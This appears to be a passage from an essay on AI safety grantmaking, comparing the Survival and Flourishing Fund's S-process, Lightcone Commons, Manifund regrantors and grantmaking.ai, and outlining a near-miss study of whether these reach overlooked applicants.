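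The S-process lets an evaluator use her share of the money to fund a project that she loves and the others dislike, which an ordinary committee might reject. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from a group of three evaluators called the Freedom Track. The institute received nothing from a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's opinions. FAR AI, a research organisation with broader support, received most of its $919,000 from that simulated evaluator.

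This shows that the S-process can support divisive work, but divisive work is not necessarily overlooked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, is one of the oldest organisations in the field. Adding new kinds of evaluator also makes little difference unless the funder trusts them. In 2025, the three Fairness Track evaluators were a quarter of the 12 people involved but directed only 5 percent of the money.

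The Survival and Flourishing Fund also made nearly $10 million of its 2025 recommendations conditional on recipients raising money from other donors, to make them less dependent on one source. Applicants who accepted such a condition got a boost in the simulation, because the outside money would add to the grant's effect. But groups that already know other donors can accept the condition more easily, so a measure meant to reduce funder concentration could increase recipient concentration.

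SFF's evaluators also have little time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that the 2026 evaluators faced more than 200 applications, and that SFF expected them to spend only about 30 hours on the work. That is about nine minutes per application, with no time left for discussion. Mowshowitz spent much longer and still felt short of time. He already knew many of the applicants, which must have helped, but a hurried evaluator can also recall more in favour of a familiar group than of an unfamiliar one.

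In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began asking nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four of the organisations, three of which received SFF grants in 2025. The nine cannot veto grants, but the process lets established recipients comment on groups that may compete with them for money.

### Sharing applications and costs

Lightcone Commons lets many funders use a version of the S-process together. Each funder ranks projects, evaluators or both, and funders who want to support the same thing split the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Suppose one funder has $10 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000, paying about $67,000 and $33,000 respectively, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000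 alone.

Applicants write one application, structured largely as they like, and all the funders can see it. The platform also imports applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a newer site for small projects. This should help people who do not know which funders to approach. Evaluators don't have to consider every application, so they have more time for subjects they understand, and they can recommend people who did not apply. Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant.

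If a project can't wait for the next funding round, a funder can give someone a budget to make immediate grants. If that person grants the project $10,000, the first $10,000 it receives in the next round replenishes their budget, and they can use the money for another project. If the project receives nothing in that round, their budget stays $10,000 smaller.

A Matthew effect could still arise among the evaluators. Habryka advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about 10 hours reading evaluations and discussions before choosing whom to follow. Many will probably start with names they recognise, and the first list of evaluators included several widely read authors. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, so directing $5 million earns them $100,000. If funders followed a few well-known evaluators, their contacts and blind spots would influence who received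 money, even if many funders joined.

By November the first round appeared to be over. The site listed an expected total of about $45 million for the round but had not published a list of recipients, so the results cannot yet show whether shared applications help unknown people.

### Independent regrantors and an open round

Regranting means giving a budget to someone outside a foundation, called a regrantor, who decides how to spend it. In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that a part-time regrantor's first $100,000 will often do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because the regrantor can pick a few excellent opportunities that a foundation has not noticed. It also says that increasing a good regrantor's budget is easier than building a larger foundation.

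One regrantor gave the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 so that he could study AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Another regrantor gave $190,000 to a project in which a PhD student and an undergraduate produced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge in AI models.

Regrantors can find people whom large foundations miss, but they find them mostly through their own contacts. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. If there were more regrantors, more people might know one, but those who don't would still depend on an open application.

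*We're building grantmaking.ai* says that AI safety has too few people to assess projects, especially small ones, and proposes a public database of projects with reviews. The site's first round, in 2026, offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. It received 581 applications and funded 33 of them (5.7 percent) with a total of $1 million. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications. If these included all 33 winners, 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million, less than 0.2 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

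Reviewers can still be swayed by reputation in an open call. The applications were mostly public, and a commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* warned that reviewers might give too much weight to recognisable names or to the first few comments. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round. The round was open to new applicants, but two of its three reviewers had been Manifund regrantors.

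No one has shown that any of these methods reaches overlooked work more often than an ordinary funder would. All have supported small or unusual projects, but their published results do not show whether those projects would otherwise have gone unfunded. A fair test would also need a definition of "overlooked" that someone could apply before the funding decision, such as having no previous grant and no co-author or colleague among the funder's evaluators.

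### What a near-miss study would need

Near-miss comparisons in other fields show that the effect of an early grant varies widely between funders, so AI safety needs its own data. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is the closest available source. It shows who would have received money if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. About four-fifths of the first extra $5 million would have gone to charities already on the main list, so the source is of little use for comparing winners with losers.

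The same software could provide better data. The S-process has no single score, but SFF could calculate the smallest total budget at which each applicant would have received anything. Applicants who needed a budget slightly below the real one would be the narrow winners, and those who needed slightly more would be the near misses. Researchers would need the following information about both groups:

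- whether they had received earlier grants from any funder, and what they had published or built
- the evaluators' estimates before and after discussion, and any changes that the funder made to the simulated result
- whether they had already received a Speculation Grant, since a near miss with $200,000 in hand is not really unfunded
- which funders they applied to afterwards, including those that turned them down
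- what they did over the next few years, even if they left the field.

The study would also have to cover the Speculation Grants, because most newcomers who fail may do so at that stage, when no Speculator supports them. SFF made 115 grants in the main round of 2026 from just over 200 applications, so about half of the applicants who reached that round succeeded.

Applicants often approach several funders, so a rejection by one may matter little if another funds them. Traag and colleagues could not follow people from one funder to another, but Lightcone Commons might make this possible because it brings together applications that people first sent elsewhere. Privacy would still be an obstacle. Even among successful applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund, 52 asked it not to publish reports on their grants, according to Bergal and colleagues. Funders could give researchers confidential access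 to the data and let them publish only totals.

Coefficient could not take part in the same way for grants it finds through its own search, because there are no rejected applications to compare them with. It would first have to record the people and groups its staff seriously considered but did not fund.

The study would need several years of records. It would need about 87 applicants on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap in later grants as large as the Dutch one (26 percent against 10), and about 290 on each side to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 30 percent against 20. With 20 close cases on each side per round, these samples would take five and 15 rounds. A funder that endorsed more projects than it could fund could get clearer results from the same number of applicants by choosing among those projects by lottery.
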